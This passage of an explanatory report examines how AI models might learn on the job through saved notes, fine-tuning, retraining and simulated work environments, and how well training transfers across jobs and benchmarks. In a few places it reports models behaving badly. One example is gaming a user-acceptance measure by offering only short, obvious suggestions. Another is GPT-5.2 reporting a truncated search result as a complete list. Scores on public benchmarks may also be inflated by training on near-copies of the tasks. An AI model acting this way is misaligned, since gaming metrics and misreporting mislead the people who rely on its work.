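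80 × 2 × 1,024 × 2 bytes = about 0.33 megabytes per token

The cache for a million tokens would take up about 330 gigabytes, more than four times the memory of an 80-gigabyte chip, and the cache for 100 million tokens would take up 33 terabytes. These sizes are illustrative, and engineers can shrink the cache. But each firm needs its own cache because its records are different, whereas all of a provider's customers can share one set of weights. Amodei also suggested that the worse results on long inputs may come from training on short ones. If so, a laboratory could fix the problem by training on longer inputs, though it would then have fewer examples for the same amount of computing, as Patel pointed out.

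### Saved notes and retrieval

A firm with 33 million tokens of records can leave most of them out of the model's input and fetch only what a task needs, which is called retrieval. When an invoice arrives, the software searches the records by exact words or by similarity of meaning and adds the best matches to the input. Slack sells such a search service, which lets agents from any supplier read conversations and decisions as they happen without copying the data.

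Retrieval works only if the search finds the relevant text. A query about payment terms for hauliers will find the policy of paying after thirty days, but it may miss the owner's message to "settle up with Tom when he turns up", because that message doesn't mention payment, terms or haulage. The model then follows the written policy with no sign that anything is wrong, whereas a person who had made this mistake once would remember that Tom is paid when he arrives.

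An agent can fill this gap by saving notes on what it learns from its own mistakes, which people may not have written down. After the haulier complains, it could note that Tom's invoices are due on arrival and file the note under his company's name, where the next search will find it.

In the *Learning on the Job* experiment, stored verdicts and corrections helped an agent far more than a fixed set of documents did. This is evidence against the strongest version of Amodei's codebase argument, which relies on a written archive alone. It also supports the middle course, because notes could hold the experience that the archive lacks. However, the result came from one model, and people had to supply the feedback.

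A note can be shared immediately with every agent allowed to read it, which is far quicker than training a new employee. But companies don't always want to share notes that widely. Anthropic's Claude Tag is a shared assistant in Slack, and administrators decide which tools and memories it may use in each channel, according to Fortune (2026). If Cirrus Sleep restricts payroll memories to the payroll channel, the warehouse agent won't see a lesson about Dana's leave. This protects her privacy, but the warehouse agent might have to learn the same lesson separately.

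Notes also remain when a firm changes models. Slack advertises that customers can replace one model with another, and those that do keep their conversations and documents. A human employee, by contrast, takes much of what she knows when she leaves. O'Connor sees an advantage in this, especially for new staff, but also a shift in power if a firm hands its accumulated knowledge to a system that somebody else owns.

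People still have to look after all this. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that at Anthropic, the share of employees' interactive Claude sessions spent managing agents rose from 10% to 22%, and that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in sessions waiting for a person. Some of that waiting may be for approvals that would be needed however much memory the agents had. Even so, Wilmers and colleagues found that non-technical employees would need half the working week to read everything their agents produced, so they would struggle to check every note as well.

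### Fine-tuning for one customer

Some skills are hard to write down. Cirrus Sleep's clerk may know how to refuse a supplier's request without annoying him but struggle to explain how she does it. A provider could fine-tune a model on 2,000 of her past emails to produce similar replies. For each email, training gives the model the supplier's message and adjusts the weights to make the clerk's actual answer more probable.

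The provider doesn't have to change the whole model. A common method called low-rank adaptation keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. One large table of weights might have 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, or about 67 million numbers. The method trains two thin tables, one of 8,192 by 16 and one of 16 by 8,192, and adds their product to the large one. Together the thin tables contain 262,144 numbers, about 0.4% as many as the large table. The provider can load Cirrus Sleep's addition when Cirrus Sleep uses the model and another firm's addition for the next customer, although keeping separate weights for each customer has drawbacks.

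This method works well for habits but poorly for single facts. If one email in 2,000 mentions Tom, the model may learn almost nothing about him from training, while a one-sentence note would be enough. Outdated information is also slow to remove. When the firm changes its refund policy, the model still learns the old policy from old emails, and weights are harder to correct than a document. The small addition also works only with the model it was trained with, so the customer needs to keep the examples to repeat the training if the provider releases a better model.

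Greenblatt thought that training of roughly this kind, with a little reinforcement learning, would fix Patel's problems with podcast editing. It might, since how to pick good clips is easier to show than to describe. Patel objects to the work of training a model on every small skill, such as recognizing the macrophages on the biologist's slides. A product that collected an employee's corrections and retrained the model overnight would remove much of that work, as long as someone or something checked the result in the morning.

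### Retraining on everybody's work

A company with many users can pool data from their sessions and train the next version of its model on it. Cursor has described retraining its coding models on interactions with users. A code editor suits this method well because users react quickly and in ways that a program can count. Whether a programmer keeps the suggested code or deletes it at once is a sign of how useful it was.

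In a simulation, the model can try the same spreadsheet task eight times and compare the scores, but a programmer at work wants one answer. The training algorithm therefore needs another standard of comparison, such as how often users keep suggestions in similar situations. Suppose they keep 30%. If a kept suggestion scores 1 and a deleted one scores 0, the average is 0.3, so a kept suggestion is 0.7 above average and a deleted one is 0.3 below. The update then makes kept suggestions more probable and deleted ones less probable, in proportion to those differences.

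The company also has to decide how often to retrain. Reinforcement learning works best on attempts by the current model, since those show what it would do now. After a month of updates, old sessions contain mistakes that the model no longer makes. Frequent retraining avoids this, but each round has less data, and a bad update reaches users sooner.

Real users are harder to fool than a faulty grader, but whether they keep a suggestion is still an imperfect measure of its quality. A model can raise the share of suggestions that users keep by offering only short, obvious ones. A programmer may keep code today and discover next month that it loses customers' orders. Silver and Sutton wanted rewards to come from consequences, and a kept suggestion is only an early consequence. The problem would be worse for a payroll model, because an employee may never find out that her final pay was wrong.

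Pooling also changes what the model learns. If hundreds of firms pay suppliers after thirty days and one pays Tom on arrival, the model will learn from the combined data to pay after thirty days. It may learn to check for exceptions, if many firms have them, but it won't learn the one for Tom unless his name appears often enough to memorise. If the model did memorise it, the customer would have good reason to object, since other customers use the same weights. Retraining therefore helps most with things many workplaces have in common. Simulated workplaces are meant to teach the same things, so data from real use is more a substitute for simulation than for a new employee's first months.

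How far this goes will depend partly on how firms feel about their records being used for training. The Economist's *You’re not sending an e-mail. You’re training a model* points out that an AI note-taker turns offhand remarks into permanent records that can be used as training material. An employer may allow this for its own agents but refuse to let a supplier use the records to train a model for its competitors.

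### Millidge's shared model

Patel reports a conversation in which Millidge suggested a way to combine specialised learning with pooling. Many agents would learn while doing jobs, then bring what they had learned back to one shared model. That model would absorb the lessons in batches through distillation, which means training one model to reproduce the behaviour of others. Each agent could be quite specialised, with what the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy calls a "cognitive core" plus the knowledge and skills for its own job.

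This goes further than retraining on user data, because the shared model would be trained on what the agents had already learned. One agent might spend a year on Cirrus Sleep's accounts and another on a hospital's. The shared model could learn from both to check old correspondence before a payment, and a new agent at a third firm would start with that habit. People pass on experience too, but they have to teach it to each newcomer.

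The hard part is deciding what to bring back to the shared weights. The Cirrus Sleep agent has learned to pay one haulier early, and the hospital's agent may have learned never to pay anyone early. A good process would bring back the reason each agent found its rule, but not the rule itself. It would also need to leave out confidential facts, although a useful lesson often depends on them. Millidge's suggestion doesn't include a procedure for this, and Patel presents it as an interesting possibility for the future.

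Patel expects great gains from AI workers that can copy and merge what they learn, but he expects no lasting lead for the first company to develop them. Companies expected earlier advantages, such as having more chat users, to keep growing on their own, but these did little to reduce competition. If he is right, there would be several shared models, each learning from a different group of customers.

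### Whether this counts as learning on the job

Keeping notes on past mistakes counts as learning on the job in the wide sense, but reading a codebase for one session doesn't. Retrieving documents that people wrote doesn't count either, however much it helps, because the model gains nothing from its own work.

Fine-tuning changes weights, but whether it counts as learning on the job in the narrow sense depends on where the examples come from. Training on the clerk's old emails is advance practice with real material, while training on the model's own replies, after she has corrected them, is learning on the job. Periodic retraining on usage data also changes weights because of work done after release. However, the model that did the work stays frozen, and its successor learns mainly what the users had in common. A product can therefore learn on the job in the narrow sense even though no individual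 copy learns the particular job it is doing.

In February 2026, Amodei told Patel that Anthropic was also working on single models that learn on the job, and that he saw a good chance of success within a year or two. One idea he mentioned was a longer input. If a session could last six months and hold everything that happened in it, the model's experience would last as long as many human jobs do. The model would be learning in the wide sense but not the narrow one, because its weights would not change.

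Amodei gave even odds that within one to three years Patel would have no preference between a human editor and an AI after working with each for six months. To pass that test, the AI would have to be better in the sixth month than in the first, but its weights wouldn't have to change.

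## Does training on some jobs carry over to others?

A model that can read a new firm's files still needs skills that the files don't contain, such as knowing when an old email might matter. Amodei expects practice on other jobs to supply those skills. Whether it does depends on how well training transfers. Researchers have measured transfer many times since late 2025, but some of their tests are much closer to the training material than others.

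### Four distances

Suppose that a model has practised payroll at Cirrus Sleep. Its next assignment could be at any of four distances:

| Distance | Example |
|---|---|
| New task | Another employee's final pay at Cirrus Sleep |
| New workplace | Final pay at a firm that uses the same payroll program |
| New tools | Final pay at a firm with a different payroll program |
| New occupation | Customs paperwork at a shipping company |

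The coverage claim, that laboratories can simulate most jobs, depends on skills transferring to new workplaces, because nobody can simulate every employer. Simulating most jobs would be much cheaper if skills also transferred to new tools. The generality claim depends on skills transferring to new occupations. A gain on new tasks at Cirrus Sleep supports neither claim, though a model that doesn't improve on them has probably just memorised answers.

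Most tests change several things at once. For example, a test at another company's service desk involves a new workplace, new records and usually new software. It makes sense to sort each result by the farthest change its test clearly involves.

### Many small workplaces and one large one

One of the clearest results comes from *DeepSeek-V3.2*, the technical report on a model DeepSeek released in December 2025. The company had an AI agent build small environments. Given a category such as trip planning, the agent collected data from the internet, put it in a database and wrote tools for searching it. Then it wrote a task, a solution and a program to check solutions, and made the task harder in stages. One task asks for a three-day trip from Hangzhou with no repeated hotels, restaurants or sights, and with a food budget that depends on the price of the second day's hotel. Finding a plan that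 fits takes a long search, but a program can check one immediately. DeepSeek kept only tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 tries, which left 4,417 tasks in 1,827 environments.

To isolate their effect, DeepSeek took a version of V3.2 that had learned only by prediction and imitation, and trained it by reinforcement learning on these tasks alone. Its scores rose substantially on three benchmarks with unfamiliar tools. In τ²-Bench, an agent serves the customers of an airline, a shop and a telecom company. In MCP-Mark and MCP-Universe, an agent uses software such as GitHub and web browsers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. DeepSeek published the gains as curves, without exact figures. V3.2-Exp, an experimental model whose reinforcement learning had covered only coding and web search, showed no such improvement.

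That comparison suggests that even a lot of programming practice won't make a model good at office work. A founder similarly told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to produce but don't transfer as well to other abilities. The invented environments helped even though they supplied only about 5% of the agent tasks in V3.2's full training set. However, the two models may have differed in other ways, and planning trips has a fair amount in common with serving an airline's customers.

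In *EnterpriseBench Corecraft*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) at Surge AI, one of the environment vendors, used a single large environment instead. It simulates Corecraft, an invented company that sells PC parts online. The model, GLM 4.6, used 23 tools to search more than 2,500 entries on subjects such as customers, orders and warranties. It went once through 1,000 customer support tasks, with 16 attempts at each. A second model scored each attempt by the share of an expert's marking criteria that it met.

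The model met every requirement in the marking scheme on 36.8% of 150 other Corecraft tasks, up from 25.4%. With so few tasks, the standard error of that difference is about 5 percentage points if the two results are independent, so the true gain could easily be 6 points or 16. In τ²-Bench's shop, a new employer with different tools, the score rose from 68.7% to 76.1%.

Mehta and colleagues also tested the model on Toolathlon, a set of 108 long tasks that range from managing servers to grading students' assignments. The score rose from 18.8% to 25.6%, or about seven more tasks, and the number solved in all three runs rose from 10 to 19. Few of these tasks resemble customer support, so the gains are evidence, weak but better than most, that the training carries over to new occupations.

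The model seems to have picked up working habits. Before training, it compared dates inconsistently when looking for orders placed within 30 days of a complaint, and afterwards it compared them explicitly. It also took more steps on Toolathlon, averaging 33 compared with 28 before. Both habits could help a payroll clerk, as could noticing when a search result is incomplete. When GPT-5.2 was asked for all of November's orders of a product, it got ten, the most that one search could return, going back only to 18 November. It reported those ten as the full list.

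Mehta and colleagues credit the realism of the simulated company, the variety of its tasks and the experts' marking schemes. But they trained in only one version of Corecraft and left comparisons with simpler tasks or cruder marking for later work. A simulated company that cost much less to build might have done as well.

### Adding more environments

*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) argues that adding tasks inside one environment trains a model for that environment but doesn't generally teach it to adapt to others. Corecraft shows that training in one environment can still help in others. Two studies from 2026 come close to testing whether 1,000 tasks would help more if they came from many companies instead of one.

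*Agent World Model* (2026) describes a way to generate environments automatically. Each one is a database with about 35 tools, and generating 100 cost about $57 in model fees. An AI reviewer found at least one bug in 74% of a sample. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 10, 100 or 526 environments. Training on 10 made it much worse than no training, 100 made it much better, and 526 made it better still. The researchers suspect that the model trained on 10 environments overfitted, meaning it learned the peculiarities of those 10.

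This is the best evidence that variety matters, but it may not separate the effect of more environments from the effect of more tasks. The 526 environments came with 3,315 tasks, or about six each. If the smaller sets had the same ratio, the model trained on ten environments saw only about 60 tasks, too few to expect good results. An experiment that kept the number of tasks constant would show whether the environments or the tasks made the difference.

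Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-World*, tested a wider range, from no environments to 1,978, with the larger Qwen3-8B. The average score on four tests rose from 18.4% to 38.5%, with smaller improvements after 500 environments. About half of the total gain came from one test of web search, where the score rose from 7% to 47%. The starting scores are those of Qwen3-8B before any extra training, but the trained model had imitated 40,000 recorded attempts by a stronger ByteDance model before reinforcement learning, so the gains reflect both imitation and practice.

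Other work supports this. *SPADE* (2026) summarises an earlier project that turned web content into practice material and found that more varied environments gave better generalisation. *Environment Scaling for Interactive Agentic Experience Collection* (2025), a survey, reports that mixing kinds of environment helps on both familiar and unfamiliar tasks, but that each addition tends to help less than the last. Returns that shrink after a few hundred environments could mean that a model has learned most of what generalises, or that automatically generated environments soon become too alike to teach it anything new.

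### What got worse

Skills learned on some tasks can fail to carry over even to similar tasks in the same game. *Training One Model to Master Cross-Level Agentic Actions via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested agents in a game about mining blocks and crafting items. One agent succeeded at 96.2% of the crafting tasks it had trained on, but its score fell sharply on tasks it hadn't seen. Another agent, which could switch between different kinds of action, dropped less, from 83.7% on familiar crafting tasks to 78.8% on new ones. Across all kinds of task, though, its score fell from 68.8% to 49.1%. A vendor's report that a model has mastered its simulated office is therefore very little evidence that the model would do well in a different office.

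Training can also weaken a skill the model already had. *Agent World Model* penalised the model for every badly formed tool call and used tasks that never required a refusal. After training, Qwen3-8B's score fell from 76.4% to 70.8% on a test of whether a model recognises that no available tool fits the request. At Cirrus Sleep, a model with this fault might look for a way to change Dana's salary when it should say that it can't.

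Dong and colleagues raised their model's overall score on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which tests whether a model calls software functions correctly, but its score on one of the simpler parts fell from 90.2% to 83.3%. They also tested EnvScaler, a rival method with 191 generated environments, and found that it made Qwen3-8B worse at two sets of programming tasks. These models are all small, and larger ones may have more room to learn new skills without losing old ones. Still, a firm that needs a particular skill could miss a decline in it by looking only at the average score.

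### Learning the work or learning the format

A model can score higher after training because it has learned to do the work better, or because it has got used to how the test presents the work. Two of these studies happen to show the difference, because they tested the same trained model in different setups. *Agent World Model* used its own interface for every benchmark, with one command to list the tools and another to call them. Its training environments used a similar interface. Dong and colleagues later tested the 8B model from *Agent World Model* in their own setup.

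| Test and tester | Qwen3-8B before training | After Agent World Model training |
|---|---|---|
| BFCL "non-live" part, *Agent World Model* | 59.6% | 80.4% |
| BFCL "non-live" part, Dong and colleagues | 90.2% | 90.2% |
| τ²-Bench, *Agent World Model* | 26.4% | 33.5% |
| τ²-Bench, Dong and colleagues | 26.2% | 34.4% |

On BFCL, the special interface seems to have lowered the untrained model's score by about 30 points, and training recovered 21 of them. Without that interface, there was no loss to recover. On τ²-Bench, both groups found a gain of seven or eight points, so some of the transfer is real. The two groups used different versions of BFCL, and Dong and colleagues are promoting their own method, so their assessment of a rival isn't neutral. But a 30-point difference in the untrained model's score is hard to explain without the interface.

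The format can also cause failures. *Agent World Model* reported that EnvScaler's BFCL score fell from 53.8% to 36.8%, while Dong and colleagues reported a rise from 40.4% to 47.6%. It isn't obvious which result is right.

A harness is the software that shows a model its tools and past steps and carries out its actions. *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that researchers often add tasks and environments but keep one harness, and it also varies the harness during training. *DIVE* (2026) has a related aim and gives each training task its own set of tools. Large models may suffer less from unfamiliar formats. DeepSeek ran V3.2 on a set of programming problems in several harnesses, and it scored between 72% and 74% each time.

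Pretraining creates another problem because benchmarks are public. A model may have read the rules of τ²-Bench's airline, or discussions of its answers, before anyone trained it in an environment. Practice might then teach it to use what it remembers. Training tasks can also overlap with a benchmark. *Agent World Model* suggests that this overlap could explain why EnvScaler does so well on τ²-Bench, since EnvScaler's developers built their environments from existing tasks.

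Developers are also deliberately making training more like real work. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek now collects cases in which its models failed its own employees, rebuilds the tools and conditions involved, and trains on the result. Later models could therefore perform better because they have practiced more kinds of work directly, even if skills transfer no better between jobs.

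Financial interest matters most where outsiders can't check the results. Surge and Mechanize are vendors, so they have more reason to praise environments than DeepSeek and ByteDance, which make models, but every team here is reporting on its own method. Even small errors need an outside reader to catch them. Dong and colleagues report that their 8B model averages 61.8% on τ²-Bench, but the three scores behind that figure (72.8%, 50.9% and 40.0%) average 54.6%. Either average is at least double Qwen3-8B's score, so the mistake doesn't change the conclusion.

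### Practice in 612 occupations

These experiments each cover few occupations. *WorkFactory* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers 612, with 112,686 tasks that each have their own request and usually their own files. In one task, an agent has to choose a supplier of shipping cartons by calculating quantities from a demand forecast and then checking which discounts apply. A strong model, GLM-5.3, attempted every task, and three smaller models learned to imitate its recorded attempts, without reinforcement learning.

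On GDPval, a benchmark of professional assignments, the largest of the three models rose from 879 to 1565 Elo, a rating based on head-to-head comparisons. By the usual formula, a lead of 686 points means winning about 98% of the time. Zeng and colleagues ruled out copying by checking that no test assignment or file was in the training set. But the model trained and took the test in the same harness, and with 612 occupations in the training set, it had very likely practised the ones in the test. The result is therefore evidence about transfer to new workplaces that use the same tools, which is the kind of transfer the coverage claim depends on most.

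The first 5,000 tasks brought 447 of the 686 points, and the last 35,000 brought 13. If those first tasks were spread evenly, the model saw about eight per occupation, which is too few to learn 612 trades. It more likely learned to read all the files, keep going and hand in a finished document. The untrained model stopped after about 25 steps on average. After 2,000 tasks it took 163 steps, and after the full set it took 86 and got better results. Such habits would help in an occupation the model had never practised, though Zeng and colleagues didn't test one.

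The quality of the examples mattered as much as their number. With the same 30,000 tasks, a model trained to imitate GLM-5.3 was rated 1483, while one trained to imitate a weaker DeepSeek model was rated 1248. That 235-point difference is almost three times what the remaining 80,000 tasks added. In a separate comparison with 5,000 tasks, planning and repairing the tasks better raised the rating by 81 points. Much of the work was fixing files that contradicted each other, the same problem as keeping Dana's leave balance consistent with her emails.

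The main results, sorted by distance, look like this:

| Farthest change | Study and base model | Practice | Test | Before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New task | Mehta and colleagues, GLM 4.6 | 1 company, 1,000 tasks | 150 other tasks there | 25.4% to 36.8% |
| New workplace | Zeng and colleagues, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 112,686 tasks to imitate | JobBench | 28.9 to 62.4 |
| New tools | *DeepSeek-V3.2*, its own imitation-trained version | 1,827 environments, 4,417 tasks | τ²-Bench, MCP-Mark, MCP-Universe | Substantial rise on all three |
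| New tools | *Agent World Model*, Qwen3-8B | 526 environments, 3,315 tasks | MCP-Universe | 6.7% to 11.2% |
| New tools | Dong and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | 1,978 environments, after imitation | MCP-Mark | 2.4% to 8.9% |
| New tools | Mehta and colleagues, GLM 4.6 | 1 company, 1,000 tasks | τ²-Bench shop | 68.7% to 76.1% |
| New occupation, for many tasks | Mehta and colleagues, GLM 4.6 | 1 company, 1,000 tasks | Toolathlon | 18.8% to 25.6% |

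Four teams have found evidence that training carries over to new tools, and at least part of the effect holds when someone else runs the test. The evidence for new occupations is one test with mixed results, from a company that sells training environments, and a gain of about seven tasks.

### Unfamiliar games

Some people would measure general skill with a test unrelated to jobs. In ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, a model plays unfamiliar interactive games and has to work out how they function by playing. Its weights don't change during the test, so it has to learn about each game in context. People can solve all of the games. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the best model at the March release, scored 0.50%, according to the April 2026 revision of the foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3*.

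The scores then rose quickly. The foundation measured 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 in July (*Claude Opus 5*, 2026) and 62.7% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The September figure comes from the foundation's standard harness, which treats all companies' models alike. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing context, which is the part of everything that has happened so far that the model keeps in view.

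This is good evidence for Amodei's view that a frozen model can learn a great deal after release. Six months earlier, a sceptic could have used the same test to argue that models can't cope with anything new. The 37-point difference between the two harnesses also suggests that a model's success in an unfamiliar setting depends heavily on how well it keeps track of its own experience, which is the purpose of saved notes.

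The result is weaker evidence about simulated jobs, because the scores don't show where the skill came from. If OpenAI trained Astra on many similar games, the result shows transfer from games to other games. Games are also unusually easy to learn from. They respond to every move, their rules stay the same, and they contain everything the player needs to know. In a job, some of that information may exist only in someone's head, as Cirrus Sleep's promise to Tom the haulier may exist only in the owner's. A model can also try every action in a game to see what happens, but doing that with a company's payroll could cause harm.

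Success at office software is also a poor guide to performance on puzzles. Dong and colleagues tested their 8B model on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test in the ARC-AGI series. It did better than the untrained Qwen3-8B but scored only 6.5%.

### Holding out whole occupations

A direct test of the generality claim would leave entire occupations out of training and vary how many are included. *LatentGym* (2026) uses the basic design on a small scale. It trains Qwen3-8B on three of four simple games (hangman and word ladder are two of the four), tests it on the fourth, and repeats this with each game left out in turn.

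With jobs, the materials already exist. *WorkGenesis* (2026) generated 20,000 units of work from 65 occupations, and *WorkFactory* has 612 occupations with an average of 184 tasks each. Researchers could set aside 60 of the 612, along with their close relatives, since a payroll clerk isn't a new occupation to a model that has trained as a bookkeeper. Then they would train copies of one model on 5,000 tasks each, drawn from different numbers of the remaining occupations:

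| Occupations in training | Tasks per occupation |
|---|---|
| 30 | about 167 |
| 100 | 50 |
| 300 | about 17 |
| 500 | 10 |

Every copy would get the same number of tasks and the same amount of compute, which avoids the flaw in *Agent World Model*. People who do the jobs should supply the tests, which should run in a harness that none of the copies has used.

Two more copies would make the scores interpretable. One, the control, would practise the tools and formats on exercises with no professional content. The other, the ceiling, would train on the 60 test occupations themselves, though on different tasks. The useful figure is then the share of the benefit of direct practice that a model gets without any:

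share transferred = (score without the occupation − control) ÷ (ceiling − control)

Suppose the control scores 30%, the ceiling 60%, and the copy that trained on 500 other occupations 54%. That copy gained 24 of the 30 points between the control and the ceiling, so the share is 80%. If the share rose steadily from 20% with 30 occupations to 80% with 500, Amodei's comparison with GPT-2 would look right, and laboratories could stop adding occupations at some point. If it stayed near 20% however many occupations the model had practised, the model would need to train on a simulation of each new occupation or learn it on the job.

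*WorkFactory* used only imitation, but the laboratories' argument is mostly about reinforcement learning, so the researchers should run the experiment with both. They should also let each copy continue for a few weeks of simulated work in the new occupation, with saved notes and corrections. A copy with broad practice might start no better than the control but need only half as many corrections to become competent. Practice on other jobs would then have sped up learning on the job without replacing it.

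## How much of real work can simulations cover?

The less training transfers from one kind of work to another, the more kinds a laboratory has to simulate. Some tasks come up every day in almost every office, while others come up once a year in a single trade, so the common tasks are fairly cheap to cover and the rest get steadily more expensive.

### A million kinds of task

The following example uses invented numbers. Suppose that all paid work consists of a million kinds of task, and that the frequency of each kind falls as one over its rank. The second most common kind then comes up half as often as the most common, and the thousandth comes up a thousandth as often. Suppose also that there is no transfer, so a model can do only the kinds it has practised. If a laboratory trains it on the commonest *k* kinds, the share of task occurrences it can handle is:

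share = (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*k*) ÷ (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000,000)

The sum on the right is about 14.39. The sum on the left is about 9.79 for 10,000 kinds, a share of 68%, and about 12.09 for 100,000 kinds, a share of 84%. If each kind needed 100 practice tasks at $1,000 each, the first 10,000 kinds would cost $1 billion. The next 90,000 would cost $9 billion and add only 16 percentage points to the share.

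Whole jobs are much harder to cover than single tasks. Suppose a job has 20 tasks drawn independently from the million kinds. With 68% coverage, the chance that the model can do all 20 is 0.68^20, or about 0.04%. With 84% coverage, it is about 3%.

Transfer changes these figures a lot. The table shows what happens if the model can also do some of the kinds it never practised:

| Unpractised kinds the model can do | Tasks covered, 10,000 kinds practised | Whole jobs covered | Tasks covered, 100,000 kinds practised | Whole jobs covered |
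|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 0.05% | 84% | 3% |
| Half | 84% | 3% | 92% | 19% |
| 80% | 94% | 27% | 97% | 52% |
| 95% | 98% | 72% | 99% | 85% |

In this example, being able to do half of the unfamiliar kinds of task helps as much as practising ten times as many kinds. Even so, a model that can do 97% of all tasks could fully take over only about half of the jobs.

The tasks in a real job tend to resemble each other, as a payroll clerk's do, so a laboratory that simulated payroll thoroughly would cover nearly all of some jobs and very little of others. It would therefore cover more jobs completely than if each job's tasks were drawn independently. But most people do more than 20 kinds of task in a year, which would lower that number.

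A firm can also employ fewer people without automating whole jobs. With 68% coverage, a model could do 13 or 14 of the average job's 20 tasks. If the tasks took equal time and nobody had to check the results, a firm with ten clerks could keep three or four for the remaining tasks. Those clerks would handle the unusual cases, which take newcomers longest to learn.

### What the benchmarks leave out

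The closest thing to an official list of all the tasks in real work is O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes occupations and what people do in them. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) counts 923 occupations and 18,796 task requirements in it. A typical task listed for accountants is preparing adjusting journal entries. Each listed task covers many different assignments, so a model could practise something from every one and still meet unfamiliar work every day. For example, O*NET is unlikely to have a separate listing for deciding which dots on one laboratory's slides are macrophages.

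Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, compared this catalogue with 43 benchmarks for AI agents, which contain 72,342 tasks between them. A language model matched a sample of about 10,000 tasks to O*NET's occupations and activities, and its matches agreed with those of two human annotators about 90% of the time. The tasks turned out to be heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics, a field with 7.6% of American employment. Other fields do most of their work on computers too, but benchmarks barely touch them:

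| Field | Share of its work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

Coverage of work activities was just as uneven. Most examples involved getting information or working with computers, and very few involved dealing with other people, which is part of nearly every job. Wang and colleagues think benchmark designers have chosen convenient work, with clear instructions and results that a program can check.

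By their count, all 43 benchmarks together cover 56.5% of the catalogue's fields. That figure equals 13 of O*NET's 23 job families, so a benchmark can apparently count as covering a whole family with very few tasks from it. Coverage of real assignments must be far lower.

Benchmarks are also only a rough guide to what laboratories train on, because most training environments are private. The people Barber and Denain interviewed described a similar tilt towards coding and office work. But *WorkFactory* has since produced practice tasks for 612 occupations, so work missing from the public benchmarks in early 2026 may have been covered in training by the autumn.

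*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) found that AI progress on text-based work was mostly gradual and spread across many kinds of task. The study used over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers, covering more than 6,000 tasks derived from O*NET. It found little sign of the jumps in particular jobs that one would expect if laboratories were covering work one job at a time. Transfer between jobs would produce this pattern, but so would better pretraining or adding practice in many fields at once. The study included only tasks that a language model could address in text, so it can't show whether models are improving at the same rate on other work.

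### Three tests of professional work

Three benchmarks come closer to paid work than most. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI chose 44 occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP, and had professionals with an average of 14 years' experience write the tasks. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, instead bought finished projects from freelancers. Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026), in *APEX-Agents*, used tasks that investment bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers had created for Mercor. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, compared the three:

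| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320, of which 220 public | 240 | 480 |
| Typical work | Research and writing | Design, video, audio, 3D models | Financial models, legal and business analysis |
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 29 hours | 2 hours |
| Files supplied | Only those the task needs | Only those the task needs | Many irrelevant ones too |
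| Grading | Experts compare the result with a professional's | Experts compare the result with a professional's | A model applies an expert's marking scheme |
| Best score, February 2026 | 74% | 4% | 30% |

A model's GDPval score is the share of tasks on which experts judged its work at least as good as a professional's. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 47%, according to Windfall Trust's *Brief #1*. Each task comes with a full description and no irrelevant material to search through. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra takes an average of 24 turns to finish a task, compared with 60 for Claude Fable 5.1.

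The public tasks are now close to useless for telling the best models apart, but they may also make those models look better than they are. Mercor has written additional tasks in the style of GDPval and kept them private:

| Model | Original public tasks | Mercor's private tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% |

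Of these four models, Fable 5 has the lowest score on the public tasks and the highest on the private ones. If the private tasks were simply harder, every model's score should have dropped by about the same amount, but the drops range from 13 to 27 points. Some developers may have trained their models on material very close to the public set. That would be a small example of the coverage problem, since practice aimed at 220 tasks would have helped much less with new tasks of the same type. However, Mercor sells this kind of data, so it gains from showing that the public tasks aren't enough.

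The Remote Labor Index is much harder. Three people judge each result, and it passes only if a reasonable client would accept it as the work they paid for. The best agent at launch passed on 2.5% of projects. In one failure, an agent delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. In roughly 400 assessments of failed work, the judges found poor quality in 46%, missing parts in 36% and corrupted files in 18%.

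Scores have since risen. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reported the top figure as 16.1% in July. Part of the rise comes from better conditions. Agents now get up to 24 hours per project, over 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticises drafts, whereas the first ones had an hour and little relevant software.

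These results also suggest that a model's success depends more on the kind of work than on how long the work takes people. Models did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. They took minutes to finish some digital art and coding that would take a person hours, but failed at things a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music or trying out a real-time game. A laboratory therefore can't assume that a model able to do a week-long project of one kind can also do the one-hour jobs that go with it.

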